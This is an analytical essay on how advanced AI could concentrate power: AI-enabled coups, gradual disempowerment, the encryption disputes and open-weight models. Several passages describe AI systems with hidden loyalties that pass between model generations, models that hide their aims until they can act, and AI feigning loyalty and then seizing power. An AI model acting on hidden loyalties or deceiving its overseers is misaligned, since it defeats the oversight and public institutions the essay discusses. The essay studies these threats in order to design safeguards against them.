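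Officials assess taxes, issue permits and pay pensions, and a language model could do much of this work. It could also stop a dissident's pension with no clerk there to question the decision. If AI systems ran the ports and power stations, a general strike would mostly hurt the strikers. A government that taxed the profits of AI companies would depend less on taxing its citizens' wages.

Governments could automate office work well before soldiering, because a program that drafts orders does not need a body. A ruler might then completely control the ministries but still have to persuade the army, roughly the reverse of Kapp's position.

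Rulers with an automated state would still depend on the people who maintain it and on whoever supplies its electricity and chips. The countries that control the supply of advanced chips could refuse to sell more, although the chips already installed would keep running for years. But the rulers would have to satisfy thousands of people instead of millions, and they could try to automate the maintenance too.

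### AI-enabled coups

An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power by a small group that relies on AI systems for work that would otherwise need many human supporters. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, argue that one could happen even in an established democracy. They expect the main danger to come from heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. The scenarios they find most plausible begin with someone who wants much less power than a coup would bring.

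The argument concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can operate robots capable of replacing soldiers. No AI system came close to this in April 2025, when the report appeared.

The most direct route is to replace people with AI systems that obey one leader. A head of state could press for military systems that put the leader's commands first, even when they are illegal, and generals who feared falling behind a foreign army might deploy such systems too quickly. The leader would need to automate only part of the army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest from intervening. Even without robots, loyal systems in civilian ministries could help the leader watch, censor and prosecute opponents until elections posed little threat.

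AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve their owner or the public while secretly favouring somebody else. Davidson and colleagues worry most about the leaders of AI companies, because a company's AI systems help to build the next generation. A hidden loyalty might pass from each generation to the next until it reached systems that the army uses. Experiments have already produced models that hide their aims until they can act on them. These experiments do not show that a hidden loyalty would survive a careful military inspection, but inspectors would be at a disadvantage if the company had much better AI than they did.

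Finally, a few people could have exclusive use of the strongest AI. Davidson and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could have enough computing power for about 10²³ operations per second. Nobody knows how much computing a human brain does, so estimates range widely, from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. If AI used computing as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between a million and ten billion AI workers. Even a million, running 168 hours a week, would work as many hours as 4.2 million people working 40-hour weeks.

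A minister or chief executive could deny everyone else access to this workforce on grounds of security. The AI workers could then design weapons, look for loopholes in the constitution or hack into military robots that others had deployed. Human employees might never learn of the plan, so they could not warn anyone.

A ruler who took power in this way might keep it longer than earlier dictators. Russell expected dictatorships to decay through intrigue, but after an AI-enabled coup the leader could replace even close allies with machines. Davidson and colleagues add that AI systems might go on pursuing the leader's goals indefinitely. Lewis thought permanent control would require rulers to redesign what people want, but if machines did all the enforcement, rulers might be able to ignore what people want.

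Thiel expects a world state to grow out of fear and regulation, but a coup in the country with the best AI could lead to one more directly. If that country already dominated all the others, whoever seized its government might effectively control the world.

All of this depends on the AI systems doing what the leader intends. If they were only pretending to be loyal, the coup might succeed for a while, but the systems might then take power themselves.

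### When refusal stops working

A leader could carry out an unlawful order after replacing only some of the people it depends on, as an invented example shows. Suppose an order to arrest the judges of the supreme court depends on 1,000 posts and fails if more than 100 people refuse. Suppose also that 20% of people would refuse. If people hold all the posts, 200 refuse and the order fails. If AI systems that always obey hold 600 of the posts, 80 of the remaining 400 people refuse and the order succeeds.

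| Posts held by AI | People left | Refusals at 20% | Result | Share of remaining people needed to stop the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 200 | Fails | More than 10% |
| 300 | 700 | 140 | Fails | More than 14% |
| 500 | 500 | 100 | Succeeds | More than 20% |
| 600 | 400 | 80 | Succeeds | More than 25% |
| 900 | 100 | 20 | Succeeds | Not even all of them would be enough |

The people in the example are as willing to refuse in the last row as in the first, but fewer of them are in a position to do so.

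The example assumes that every post matters equally, that the leader cannot replace people who refuse, and that the refusal rate stays at 20% among those who remain. It also assumes that people decide separately. A soldier who sees others refuse may find the courage to join them, so 80 refusals could grow to more than 100. But the leader could choose which posts to automate. If surveillance revealed the 200 people who would refuse, replacing 100 of them would be enough.

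The assumption that the AI systems always obey matters most. If the 600 systems refused unlawful orders, there would be 680 refusals, and the order would fail by a much wider margin than when people held every post.

With 80 people already refusing, only 21 of the systems would have to refuse to stop the order. If the government had bought its systems from several independent suppliers, one supplier whose systems held 21 posts could be enough. If all 600 ran on the same model, they would probably all behave the same way, and the leader would only need to get that model changed.

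Even if AI systems reliably refused unlawful orders, a leader who controlled the legislature could make an order lawful before giving it. Somebody also has to decide what the systems should treat as unlawful. If a company decides, it gains a veto over an elected government. If the president's lawyers decide, the systems may carry out orders they were meant to refuse.

### Building in safeguards

Davidson and colleagues want developers to include rules against helping with coups in the documents that describe how their models should behave and in their contracts with governments. Several independent groups would test whether the models followed the rules, and auditors would examine the models, their training data and the code for hidden loyalties. Each developer's security would have to protect against its own senior executives as well as outsiders, which is unusual because executives normally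 decide who has access to what.

Developers would also share information about how they use their computing power and what their models can do, and give several independent institutions access to their most capable systems. Governments would require these measures by law or as a condition of purchase. They would also buy military AI from more than one supplier and ensure that no single person directed enough of it to stage a coup.

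A leader on the way to seizing power could remove many of these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues admit this, but reply that nobody could remove all of them alone, and that some leaders would consider a coup only if they saw a clear opportunity. Their reply is reasonable for a leader who drifts towards a coup, but weaker for one who has planned it for years and can appoint the people who run the safeguards.

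Leaders could also use the safeguards as a pretext. In a LessWrong discussion of the report *AI-enabled coups*, a commenter imagined leaders reducing the risk by putting their own allies in charge of AI companies and acting against people they dislike. The commenter did not endorse this scenario, but it is plausible, because coup leaders have often claimed to be preventing someone else's coup.

Wider access to the best AI also conflicts with the kind of ban that Bostrom considered. A model that helps a parliament monitor the army might also help a terrorist make a pathogen. Sharing the model with only a few institutions reduces the conflict, but somebody has to choose those institutions.

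### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose their influence even if nobody tries to seize power. Rules against coups would not help in that case.

The argument starts from the fact that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because none of them could work without people. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or shop, but they also influence them just by being needed. In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money and customers have earned some to spend.

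If AI did people's work better and more cheaply, workers would earn less, and unless governments redistributed income, people would have less to spend. Firms that kept human managers would lose business to firms that did not. Students would see little point in training for jobs that AI would soon do, so fewer people would be able to do those jobs. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens. Each of these changes could be legal, and some would be popular.

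Kulveit and colleagues think people would find it hard to stop this even if they noticed, because a change in one part of society adds to the pressure on the others. For example, a company that profits from replacing its workers can spend some of the money on lobbying and persuasion, and the resulting laws can help it replace more of them.

In relative disempowerment, the milder outcome, people stay well off, perhaps through investments or a basic income, but make an ever smaller share of the decisions about what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities such as heating, because businesses run by AI outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

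A successful coup gives power to a small group. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a process in which power may instead pass to AI systems that work too fast for anyone to supervise, or nobody may really have it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably reach them. By that definition, people can lose control without AI gaining it, just as a town cut off by a flood can lose control of its food supply without anyone else gaining it.

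Kulveit and colleagues do not show that any of this will happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume that AI progress will be uninterrupted and that voters will not use their remaining power in time. Norway's experience suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government gets much of its money from sources other than its citizens' work. But the Norwegian government still needs Norwegians as soldiers, teachers and officials, so Norway is only a partial test.

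Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the coups report, described a future between these two in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice on global problems. In it, elections continue, and the candidate who offers the nicest material benefits wins. People are getting rich and do not object. A handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else believes. Hadshar doubts that checks and balances, which evolved to work at human speed, will automatically work at the speed of AI. For example, a court that needs two years to hear a case would be a weak check on a company whose AI systems could change its whole business in a week.

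Measures against the gradual loss of human influence could increase the danger of a coup. Competition drives much of that loss, and a strong central government could slow it by taxing automation or reserving some decisions for people. But the more power a government has over AI, the more a coup leader could gain by capturing that government.

### How likely is it?

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, a pseudonymous essay for Forethought's newsletter (nonplus, 2026), gives the most detailed recent estimate. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. Power is far more widely spread today. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's GDP, no company earns as much as 1%, and more than two billion people live in electoral democracies.

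The 23% figure assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that both conditions hold would put the total chance of this outcome at about 11.5%, plus any risk that remains if either condition fails.

More than half of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes led by companies alone add up to about 8%, roughly a third of the total. The essay's explanation is that a government can notice when one of its own companies is growing too strong and step in. This is persuasive for a company that grows openly, but less so for one that uses hidden loyalties to keep the government from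 noticing.

These numbers are mostly judgement. The essay gives wide ranges and combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. The model may help its author think consistently, but it isn't based on past AI-enabled coups, because there haven't been any.

Other people's guesses differ widely. *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, another LessWrong post, gives a probability above 50% that the current course leads by default to stable autocracy, and includes a simulation in which this can no longer be prevented after about 2027. The two figures measure different things, since an autocracy can have thousands of people in charge, but they also reflect different assumptions about how quickly institutions can respond.

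Forethought published both *AI-Enabled Coups* and the 23% estimate, so their agreement is only weak support for either. A LessWrong guide, also called *Extreme power concentration*, names just three organisations that do most of the work on the subject, including Forethought. The essay's ranking of the routes seems more useful than its total. Heads of government already command armies and police, while company leaders would have to acquire that kind of power or get around it.

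### One project or several

The essay's two largest routes support opposite conclusions about whether to merge a country's AI companies into one government-led project. Someone who mainly fears that an autocracy will pull ahead may want the merger because it would combine the best researchers and chips. But anyone more worried about a president working with a leading AI company has a reason to oppose it, since it would bring the two together from the start.

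Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government-led project in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He argued that start-ups could not protect their models from foreign spies. He also thought that something powerful enough to overthrow a government should be under a public chain of command within centuries-old institutions, rather than under a company's chief executive.

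Events in 2026 have strengthened part of this case. September's voluntary accord between President Trump and the AI companies leaves audits to the companies' own boards. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, points out that no public authority receives reports or can impose sanctions. Days earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. A single project would have no domestic rival to overtake it if it stopped to fix a fault.

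But companies' failure to police themselves is a reason for public inspection, and a government can inspect five companies without merging them. The case for a merger also depends on the claim that, even under inspection, competition would make the companies reckless or spies would steal from them.

Davidson and colleagues recommend avoiding centralisation unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. They think a coup would be significantly more likely if only one project were developing the most advanced AI. Outsiders would have no comparable AI to help them detect a hidden loyalty or resist the people in charge. In the invented example, 21 posts filled by an independent supplier could stop an unlawful order, but a complete merger would leave no independent supplier.

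*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) extends this reasoning beyond one country. It proposes spreading data centres and the most important parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties within each country. A president who captured one government would still face other democracies with strong AI.

Having several AI projects may still give less protection than their number suggests. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* reports that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. A government could pressure many developers through those three companies. And if one developer's AI began to improve itself rapidly, the others might fall too far behind to act as a check. Davidson and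 colleagues accept that the risk would be serious even with several equally capable companies.

A government-led project also does not have to answer to one person. Davidson and colleagues would divide decision-making authority and share access to the AI with people outside the project. For example, a legislature could have its own technical staff and use the same models as the president. Several democracies could also run the project jointly so that no single head of government could direct it, though they might be slow to agree.

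The choice depends mainly on whether competing companies are more likely to cause a disaster than the people running a merged project are to abuse it. Nobody can currently measure either risk. Letting companies compete under compulsory public inspection looks safer for now, partly because that choice is easier to reverse. If inspection failed, a government could still merge the companies later. The people in charge of a single project could refuse to break it up, with the country's best AI to help them. The danger in waiting is that one company, or an autocracy abroad, could get so far ahead that a merger would come too late.

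## How dispersed innovators can check a central state

People outside a government AI project could resist its leaders more easily if they had powerful technology of their own. Whether they can get it depends largely on what it costs. In October 1945, George Orwell complained in *You and the Atom Bomb* that newspapers were printing diagrams of protons and ignoring the urgent question of how hard the bomb was to make.

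Orwell argued that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make, and that when it is cheap and simple, "the common people have a chance". He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles and hand grenades democratic ones. He thought the American and French revolutions had been possible because people could make muskets almost anywhere. Rifles were more complex, but they were cheap and easy to smuggle, so Boers, Bulgarians and Moroccans could fight for independence and sometimes win. He believed that every later development had favoured the state, and that the atomic bomb would continue the trend because only three or four countries could make one.

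Orwell allowed for exceptions, and there were later some big ones. He expected two or three super-states to divide the world and leave subject peoples with even less hope. He was right about the "cold war", a phrase he used in the essay. But dozens of colonies won independence over the next thirty years, and guerrillas with rifles and mines outlasted nuclear powers in Vietnam and Afghanistan. A nuclear bomb is little use to a government that wants to rule and tax a city, because it would destroy the city. Orwell's test therefore works better if we apply it to the cost of the weapon that would decide the conflict at hand, which may not be the most powerful weapon of the age.

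Inventors can offer more than weapons. They might limit a state by giving citizens tools of defence, building up rival centres of power, using knowledge that no central planner has, or leaving for another country.

### What each check needs

Technologies other than weapons can also serve as tools of defence. Paul Tucker, a former Bank of England official, argues in Engelsberg Ideas' *The fragile equilibrium of technology, liberty and power* that technical progress has mostly increased people's capacity to resist their rulers. Firearms did this directly, while factories brought workers together, which helped them press for group rights and later for the vote.

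For a tool to protect citizens, they must be able to get it and keep using it without the state's permission, and the state must have no easy way around it. Orwell included the second condition when he wrote that a simple weapon helps the weak "so long as there is no answer to it". A curtain protects a conversation from a policeman across the street, but not from a microphone in the lamp. Tucker fears that surveillance is now reversing the old pattern. He cites research on China by David Yang and colleagues, who found that surveillance reduces protest and that protest leads the state to invest more in advanced technology. He notes that people can film their own dealings with officials, but they still need a court that will consider the footage.

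Thiel puts his hopes in rival centres of power. According to *Peter Thiel's katechon theology* (Mulgrave, 2026), he thinks people always tend to gather power in one place, and that technological advance counteracts this by creating new kinds of power. Whatever held off a world state in one age is no longer enough in the next, so invention has to continue.

Dispersed innovators can check a central state only if new technology gives power to people who don't already hold it. Orwell thought the aeroplane and the radio had strengthened governments instead. He said the aeroplane had made frontiers impassable and the radio had helped governments to insulate their people from foreigners, although people had expected the aeroplane to abolish frontiers and the radio to bring nations together. Thiel also says that technological advance stopped in about 1970. If it did, and if innovation keeps power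 divided, the next half-century should have brought a world state closer, yet the Soviet Union broke up into fifteen countries. Thiel could reply that computing, which he usually treats as an exception to the stagnation, kept power divided. But computing also produced a few giant companies and most of the surveillance that Tucker worries about.

The Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the facts a planner would need exist only as scattered and often contradictory pieces in the minds of separate people. A shipper knows which steamers are sailing half empty, and an estate agent knows which opportunities will be gone next week. Statistics lose this kind of knowledge because they lump together things that differ in ways that matter. Prices convey some of it. If a source of tin disappears, the price rises and thousands of users economise,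 although hardly any of them know why.

The same reasoning applies to invention, since an official who chooses research projects can't know what a technician noticed yesterday. However, Hayek conceded that a group of experts might have the best scientific knowledge if somebody could choose them well. A state also needs far less knowledge to stop projects than to run them, since an official can close every private laboratory without knowing what any of them was about to discover. The state then loses the inventions those laboratories would have made, but this restrains it only if it wants those inventions or fears a rival who will have them.

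Inventors who leave need a way out of their own country, another country that will accept them, and skills they can take with them. A programmer can work almost anywhere, but an engineer at a chip factory has to leave the factory behind. In the 1930s Nazi persecution drove many Jewish physicists out of Germany and Austria. Two of them, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated in Birmingham in 1940 that a uranium bomb could be small enough to build. Germany lost people it could have used, but their departure limited Germany by making other states stronger.

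A world state would rule out emigration and, with no rival states to compete against, would be harmed less by losing inventions. Citizens would have to rely on domestic rivals to the government, if any survived, and on whatever tools of defence they could make or hide.

### Mansfield's objection to Hayek

Followers of Hayek use the term spontaneous order for an arrangement that people create together without anyone designing it, such as a market or a language. In an interview on Conversations with Tyler, Harvey Mansfield said that spontaneous order is meant to be a form of rational control. He traced the idea to Machiavelli, who wanted to free people from restraint and let nobles and commoners fight it out, as they had in ancient Rome. Mansfield objected that spontaneous order always starts out smothered and inhibited, so somebody has to free it, and "that doesn't happen spontaneously".

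Inventors need more than good ideas to escape a guild monopoly or a censor. Someone with power has to abolish the monopoly or protect people who publish, and a state that can do this can also decide not to.

Hayek's essay suggests a reply. He wrote that the dispute over planning was about whether one authority should plan for everybody or many people should plan for themselves. A legislature that abolishes a licence acts deliberately, but it doesn't need to know what people will invent without one. Hayek's argument about knowledge therefore still holds, and in later books he defended general rules of this kind.

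Mansfield's argument still gives reason to doubt that inventors can restrain the state unaided. Their freedom depends partly on laws, which a ruler can change. They are safer where courts, legislators and large companies have their own reasons to resist the executive, as they did in the American dispute over encryption.

### The Clipper chip

Until the 1970s, governments had advanced encryption almost to themselves. Two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key, a number used to scramble and unscramble the text. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published public-key cryptography, a method in which each person has two linked keys. Anyone can use the public key to scramble a message, but only the owner of the private key can unscramble it. Strangers could now communicate secretly without meeting first. By the end of the decade, American officials were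 discussing how to respond (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015, *Doomed to Repeat History?*).

Some programmers saw the method as a way to escape the state. Timothy May, a former Intel physicist, predicted in *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* (1988) that untraceable messages and payments would completely change governments' ability to regulate and tax. He admitted that criminals would use the technology too, and that it might even create markets for assassination, but he thought nothing would stop it. May helped found the cypherpunks, a group that aimed to protect privacy by writing and giving away encryption software. Hughes (1993) declared in *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* that "a widely dispersed system can't be shut down" and that laws against cryptography apply only within a nation's borders.

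The American government had some influence over the companies that made encryption products. People could use any encryption they liked within the United States, but the law classed it as a munition, so exporting it required an arms licence. Even posting free encryption software on the internet required one. Many companies sold weaker versions abroad or stayed out of foreign markets.

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt calls on ordinary telephones. Blaze (2011), who was a young researcher at the company at the time, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that officials worried criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an alternative, and the government persuaded AT&T to adopt it by promising to buy a large number of the new devices, which cost more than $1,000 each. AT&T recalled the original model.

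The alternative was the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration announced on 16 April 1993. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) presented it as a voluntary way to give people better privacy while letting the police keep listening to "terrorists, drug dealers, and other criminals". Officials pointed out that the chip gave the police no new legal powers, since they would still need authorisation for each wiretap. The White House directed the Attorney General to pay for the government's devices from a Justice Department fund of forfeited assets.

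The system relied on key escrow, in which somebody else holds a copy of the key. When a factory made a device, it would deposit the two halves of the device's key in two separate databases. At the start of each call, the chip would send a block of data containing the device's serial number and a scrambled copy of the key for that call. Police could record the block and the call, show their authorisation to the two agencies that held the halves, and combine the halves to recover the conversation. Because both halves were needed, one corrupt agency could not do this alone.

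This was a fairly mild form of control technology because it required court orders and divided authority. But officials would not promise that the plan would remain voluntary. Asked whether the government might restrict stronger devices if the plan failed, the White House called this "a fundamental policy question" for its review. It also declined to say that Americans had a right to unbreakable encryption.

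On the day of the announcement, the group Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility called for a public debate. Banisar (1993) sent the group's statement, *CPSR Statement on White House Plan*, to the cypherpunks the next morning. Other critics asked why criminals would choose a phone that the government had said it could tap, how anyone would protect databases containing so many keys, and why they should trust an encryption method that the NSA had designed in secret. The administration went ahead anyway in February 1994, and the White House's *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994) repeated the warning about terrorists and drug dealers.

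That spring Blaze found a serious flaw. The chip was supposed to work only if the user sent a valid block of data for the police, but its check was so weak that a user could get it to accept a useless block and so have the NSA's strong encryption without government access. Blaze had found the flaw using equipment the NSA gave him, and the agency had agreed that he could publish his results. Some AT&T executives were unhappy, but his managers at the company's research laboratories defended him. Only AT&T ever made a full product with the system.

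### How the dispute ended

Blaze's discovery, which Kehl and colleagues call the "final death blow" to the Clipper chip, did not end the escrow policy. The government spent several more years proposing other kinds of escrow, including software versions in which an approved company would hold the keys. Engineers could also have strengthened the chip's check. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that the decisive factor was the industry's warning that escrow would hold back American technology companies in world markets. This explanation fits the later history better, because foreign customers had little reason to buy equipment that the US government could unlock, however well it worked.

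Meanwhile, federal prosecutors spent about three years investigating whether Phil Zimmermann had broken the export rules when his free email encryption program, PGP, spread abroad. They dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. The State Department let another programmer, Philip Karn, export a cryptography textbook but not a disk with the same source code. Karn sued, and a federal judge sided with the government.

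The mathematician Daniel Bernstein did better. He had wanted to publish an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley, and argued that the First Amendment protected source code as speech. A district judge agreed, and in May 1999 so did two of the three judges on an appeals panel. The appeals court withdrew that ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its export rules before they did. The challengers therefore never won a final judgment against those rules, though the government had good reason to fear one.

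Congress was also turning against the restrictions. Slate's *The Lessons of the Crypto Wars* (2015) describes wide support in the late 1990s for a bill to protect strong encryption. In 1996 the government moved most commercial encryption off the munitions list. It then offered to let companies export stronger products if they kept copies of the keys, but dropped that condition under pressure. In September 1999 it removed nearly all limits on exporting retail encryption products.

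Each of the four checks helped. Public-key cryptography gave citizens a tool that worked. Blaze knew, or could discover, something the NSA's designers had missed. Large companies had the money and lobbyists to act as a rival centre of power. Foreign firms were already selling encryption, so American controls mostly sent customers to them.

But Hughes was only partly right that nobody can shut down a dispersed system. For years the export rules helped to keep encryption out of products that ordinary people used, though they did not destroy it. Most people got strong encrypted messaging only when companies built it in, as WhatsApp did for a billion users in 2016. May's prediction that encryption would transform taxation was further off. Rich countries now collect a slightly larger share of national income in tax than they did when he made it.

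### How states recovered access

Governments looked for ways around the encryption they could no longer prevent. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents showing that the agency collected data from American internet companies and had secretly worked to weaken encryption products and standards. The next year Apple and Google announced that they would encrypt phones by default. FBI director James Comey asked Congress to require companies to keep a way in for police with a warrant, which revived the argument of 1993.

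In 2016 the FBI tried to force Apple to help unlock the iPhone of Syed Farook, one of two attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI dropped the case after paying outsiders to break into the phone. Brookings' *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy* presents the case as a continuation of the Clipper dispute. Britain passed a law in 2016 that let officials order companies to help them get access to encrypted data, and Australia passed a similar one in 2018. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering its strongest cloud encryption to new British customers after a secret order from the government.

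Police also found a way to get criminals to use phones that the government could tap. The Clipper plan had needed criminals to accept a tap they knew about, but from 2018 the FBI secretly ran Anom, a company that sold encrypted phones to criminals and copied every message to the police. More than 12,000 of its devices were in use when police forces around the world made over 800 arrests in 2021.

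Most ways around encryption cost the state more per person watched than tapping an unencrypted cable, because detectives have to hack a particular phone, plant an agent or serve an order on a company. Encryption therefore hinders a government much more in reading everyone's messages than in reading a particular suspect's. It would do little against Bostrom's freedom tags.

### Orwell's test and AI

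Training an advanced AI model costs far more than running it. At $2 per chip per hour, renting the chips for a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million, before salaries and failed experiments. A finished model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes. It would fit on eight H100 chips, which have 640 gigabytes of memory in total and rent for about $16 an hour at the same rate. If the developer publishes the parameters, a newspaper, a union or a criminal gang could run the model at that price.

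In late 2026 the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. They trail the strongest models on public sale by some months, and the leading American developers have even better models that they have not released. A gap of several months hardly matters to a journalist who wants help reading a government budget, but it is serious for a dissident if the government's model can find security flaws in the dissident's software that the dissident's own model cannot.

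The libertarian essay *The Threats of AI Come from the State*, published by Mises Wire, predicts that AI models will help citizens summarise legislation, analyse public spending and check officials' claims. It says a lot could depend on whether future AI is mostly open, decentralised and encrypted. These conditions are sensible, but current open-weight models only partly meet them.

People who already have a published model can use it without anyone's permission, but they need permission, at least indirectly, to get the next one. Its developer has to get chips, usually from Nvidia or Huawei, and American export licences affect how many Nvidia chips Chinese companies can buy. China's government, which already makes companies register public generative AI services, could tell them to stop publishing their best models. If every developer stopped publishing models today, a published model that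 is six months behind the leading ones would be a year and a half behind in a year, assuming the leaders kept up their pace.

For now, much of the protection from open-weight models depends on rivalry between states. An American president would find it hard to withdraw advanced AI from the public while Chinese companies were giving it away. But people who used the Chinese models would be relying on tools made under another government. These models often avoid or distort subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive. Users can retrain a published model to correct this, but a hidden loyalty built into a model would be much harder to find.

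AI also differs from rifles in a way that favours the state. Each rifle needs a person to fire it, so when everybody had one, the side with more people had an advantage. AI models do not each need a person to operate them, so cheap access to a capable assistant does not give citizens force equal to that of a state with far more chips. A government with 100,000 H100 chips could run 12,500 of the eight-chip servers for every one the newspaper had, even if both used the same published model.

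### The same tools for attackers

The main objection to spreading powerful technology is that some people who receive it will use it to attack others. Orwell wrote in 1945 that if the bomb had been as cheap as a bicycle or an alarm clock, it might have ended "the highly-centralised police State", but it might also have returned the world to barbarism. Bostrom's case for surveillance starts from much the same possibility. Open-weight models raise a milder form of the problem, because users can often remove their safeguards with some further training.

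In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, tries to answer the objection without a stronger central state. Like Bostrom, he wants to speed up protective technologies, but he backs only those that do not give central authorities more power. He thinks free and decentralised societies do best where defence is easy. Where attack is easy, he expects either catastrophe or a ruler who takes over as everybody's protector and never gives up power. He therefore criticises supporters of decentralised AI who pay too little attention to defence. Unlike Thiel, he does not rely on invention in general to keep power divided.

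He illustrates the idea with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Sensors in sewers have caught earlier outbreaks, filters clean the air in most buildings, and people carry testers that detect the virus in a breath. About 60% of people wear a mask when the tester warns them and stay at home if they are infected. The disease dies out within two months, although nobody has forced the other 40% to do anything.

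As an invented example, suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and clean air halves that to 1.5. If 60% of people then take precautions that cut the infections they cause by two-thirds, the average falls by 40%, to 0.9, so each round of infections is smaller than the last and the outbreak shrinks. These defences work even though 40% of people ignore the advice, whereas a surveillance state that hunted for people making germs might have to stop at least 99.9% of them.

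These measures would not stop every germ. If each infected person normally infected ten others, the measures would only reduce that to three, and the outbreak would keep growing. Refitting a country's schools and offices with air filters also takes years, while a developer can publish a model in an afternoon. Buterin admits that avoiding central control makes it harder to earn money from an invention, and he wants new ways to fund projects that benefit everyone. Mansfield could fairly say that this kind of order does not arise spontaneously either.

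A technology escapes the dilemma if giving it to everybody, including the most dangerous people, still leaves others safer on the whole.

| Technology | Protection it gives | What an attacker gains | Does it escape? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air filters and home virus tests | Fewer infections without monitoring people centrally | Very little | Yes |
| Software with fewer security holes | Harder for states and criminals to hack | Safer computers of their own | Mostly |
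| Encryption | Private messages and payments | A place to plan, but no new weapon | Mostly |
| Small armed drones | Some ability to resist an army | A cheap means of assassination | No |
| Open-weight AI models | Expert help that a government cannot switch off | The same help, with the safeguards removed | Depends on what the model can do |
| Equipment for making dangerous germs | Almost none for an ordinary citizen | A possible weapon of mass killing | No |

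Encryption is a good check on a central state because it mainly hides what people do and adds little to the harm they can cause. That was also true in the 1990s, when the American government could lose the argument over encryption without putting a city at risk. General-purpose AI is harder to judge, because one model may be able to repair software, break into it and explain how to grow a virus, and the judgement could change from year to year as models improve. A developer could publish a model that is good at finding and fixing software faults but was trained on little biology, though people might later add the biology.

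Buterin would supplement defence with other measures for AI that might become uncontrollable within a few years. He would first make people legally liable for the damage AI does. Liability could extend to the owners of equipment that an AI system hacks, which would give them a reason to secure it. If the danger called for something stronger, he would favour a way to cut the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips, but not home computers, would stop working unless they received weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one with no military ties. The signatures would authorise either every chip or none, so a government could not quietly exempt its army.

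Buterin distrusts central control, but this proposal is a central off switch. Requiring all three signatures makes it hard to keep dangerous AI running, but it also lets any one of the three signatories shut down every large data centre, or threaten to. A state that could make its own chips might leave out the lock. Buterin calls both liability and the pause stopgaps, because something that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, the rate estimated earlier, a training run that needs 29,000 chips now would need about four by then, and a switch in large data centres would no longer stop it.

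## When innovators and the state depend on each other

Many inventors want the government as a customer, unlike the cypherpunks, who wanted it to leave them alone. In the early 1960s the American military and space programmes bought nearly all the integrated circuits made. The chips were too expensive for most commercial products, but orders for missile guidance systems and the Apollo computer gave manufacturers the practice they needed to make them cheaply. People who ran PGP at home thirty years later relied on a chip industry that missile orders had helped to fund.

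Mansfield's argument about gunpowder explains why governments spend money this way. A country that has to match its rivals' weapons needs people who can invent them, so it has a reason to fund inventors and not drive them abroad. On Conversations with Tyler, Mansfield credited the argument to Leo Strauss, who thought people could improve modernity but not reverse it. Strauss feared what a universal tyrant would do with science, but he saw no way for rival states to give it up.

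Mansfield limited the argument to defence. He said that other new developments may be good, but no country has to have them. Military rivalry gives a state a strong reason to pay for a rocket laboratory and hardly any reason to tolerate an encrypted messaging service. A ruler could therefore reward some inventors generously and repress everyone else, as long as the favoured inventors still produced something useful.

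### Facial recognition in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) found evidence that an autocracy and an AI industry can strengthen each other. They examined whether unrest in China leads the police to buy facial recognition technology, whether buying it reduces later unrest, and whether the companies that sell it then invent more.

They used a database of news reports to identify 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They matched nearly three million government contracts with a list of 7,837 facial-recognition companies and found 28,023 contracts with police forces and other security agencies. One contract, in Heilongjiang province, was for a system covering at least 30 million people. They measured invention by counting the new software and major upgrades that companies registered with a government ministry.

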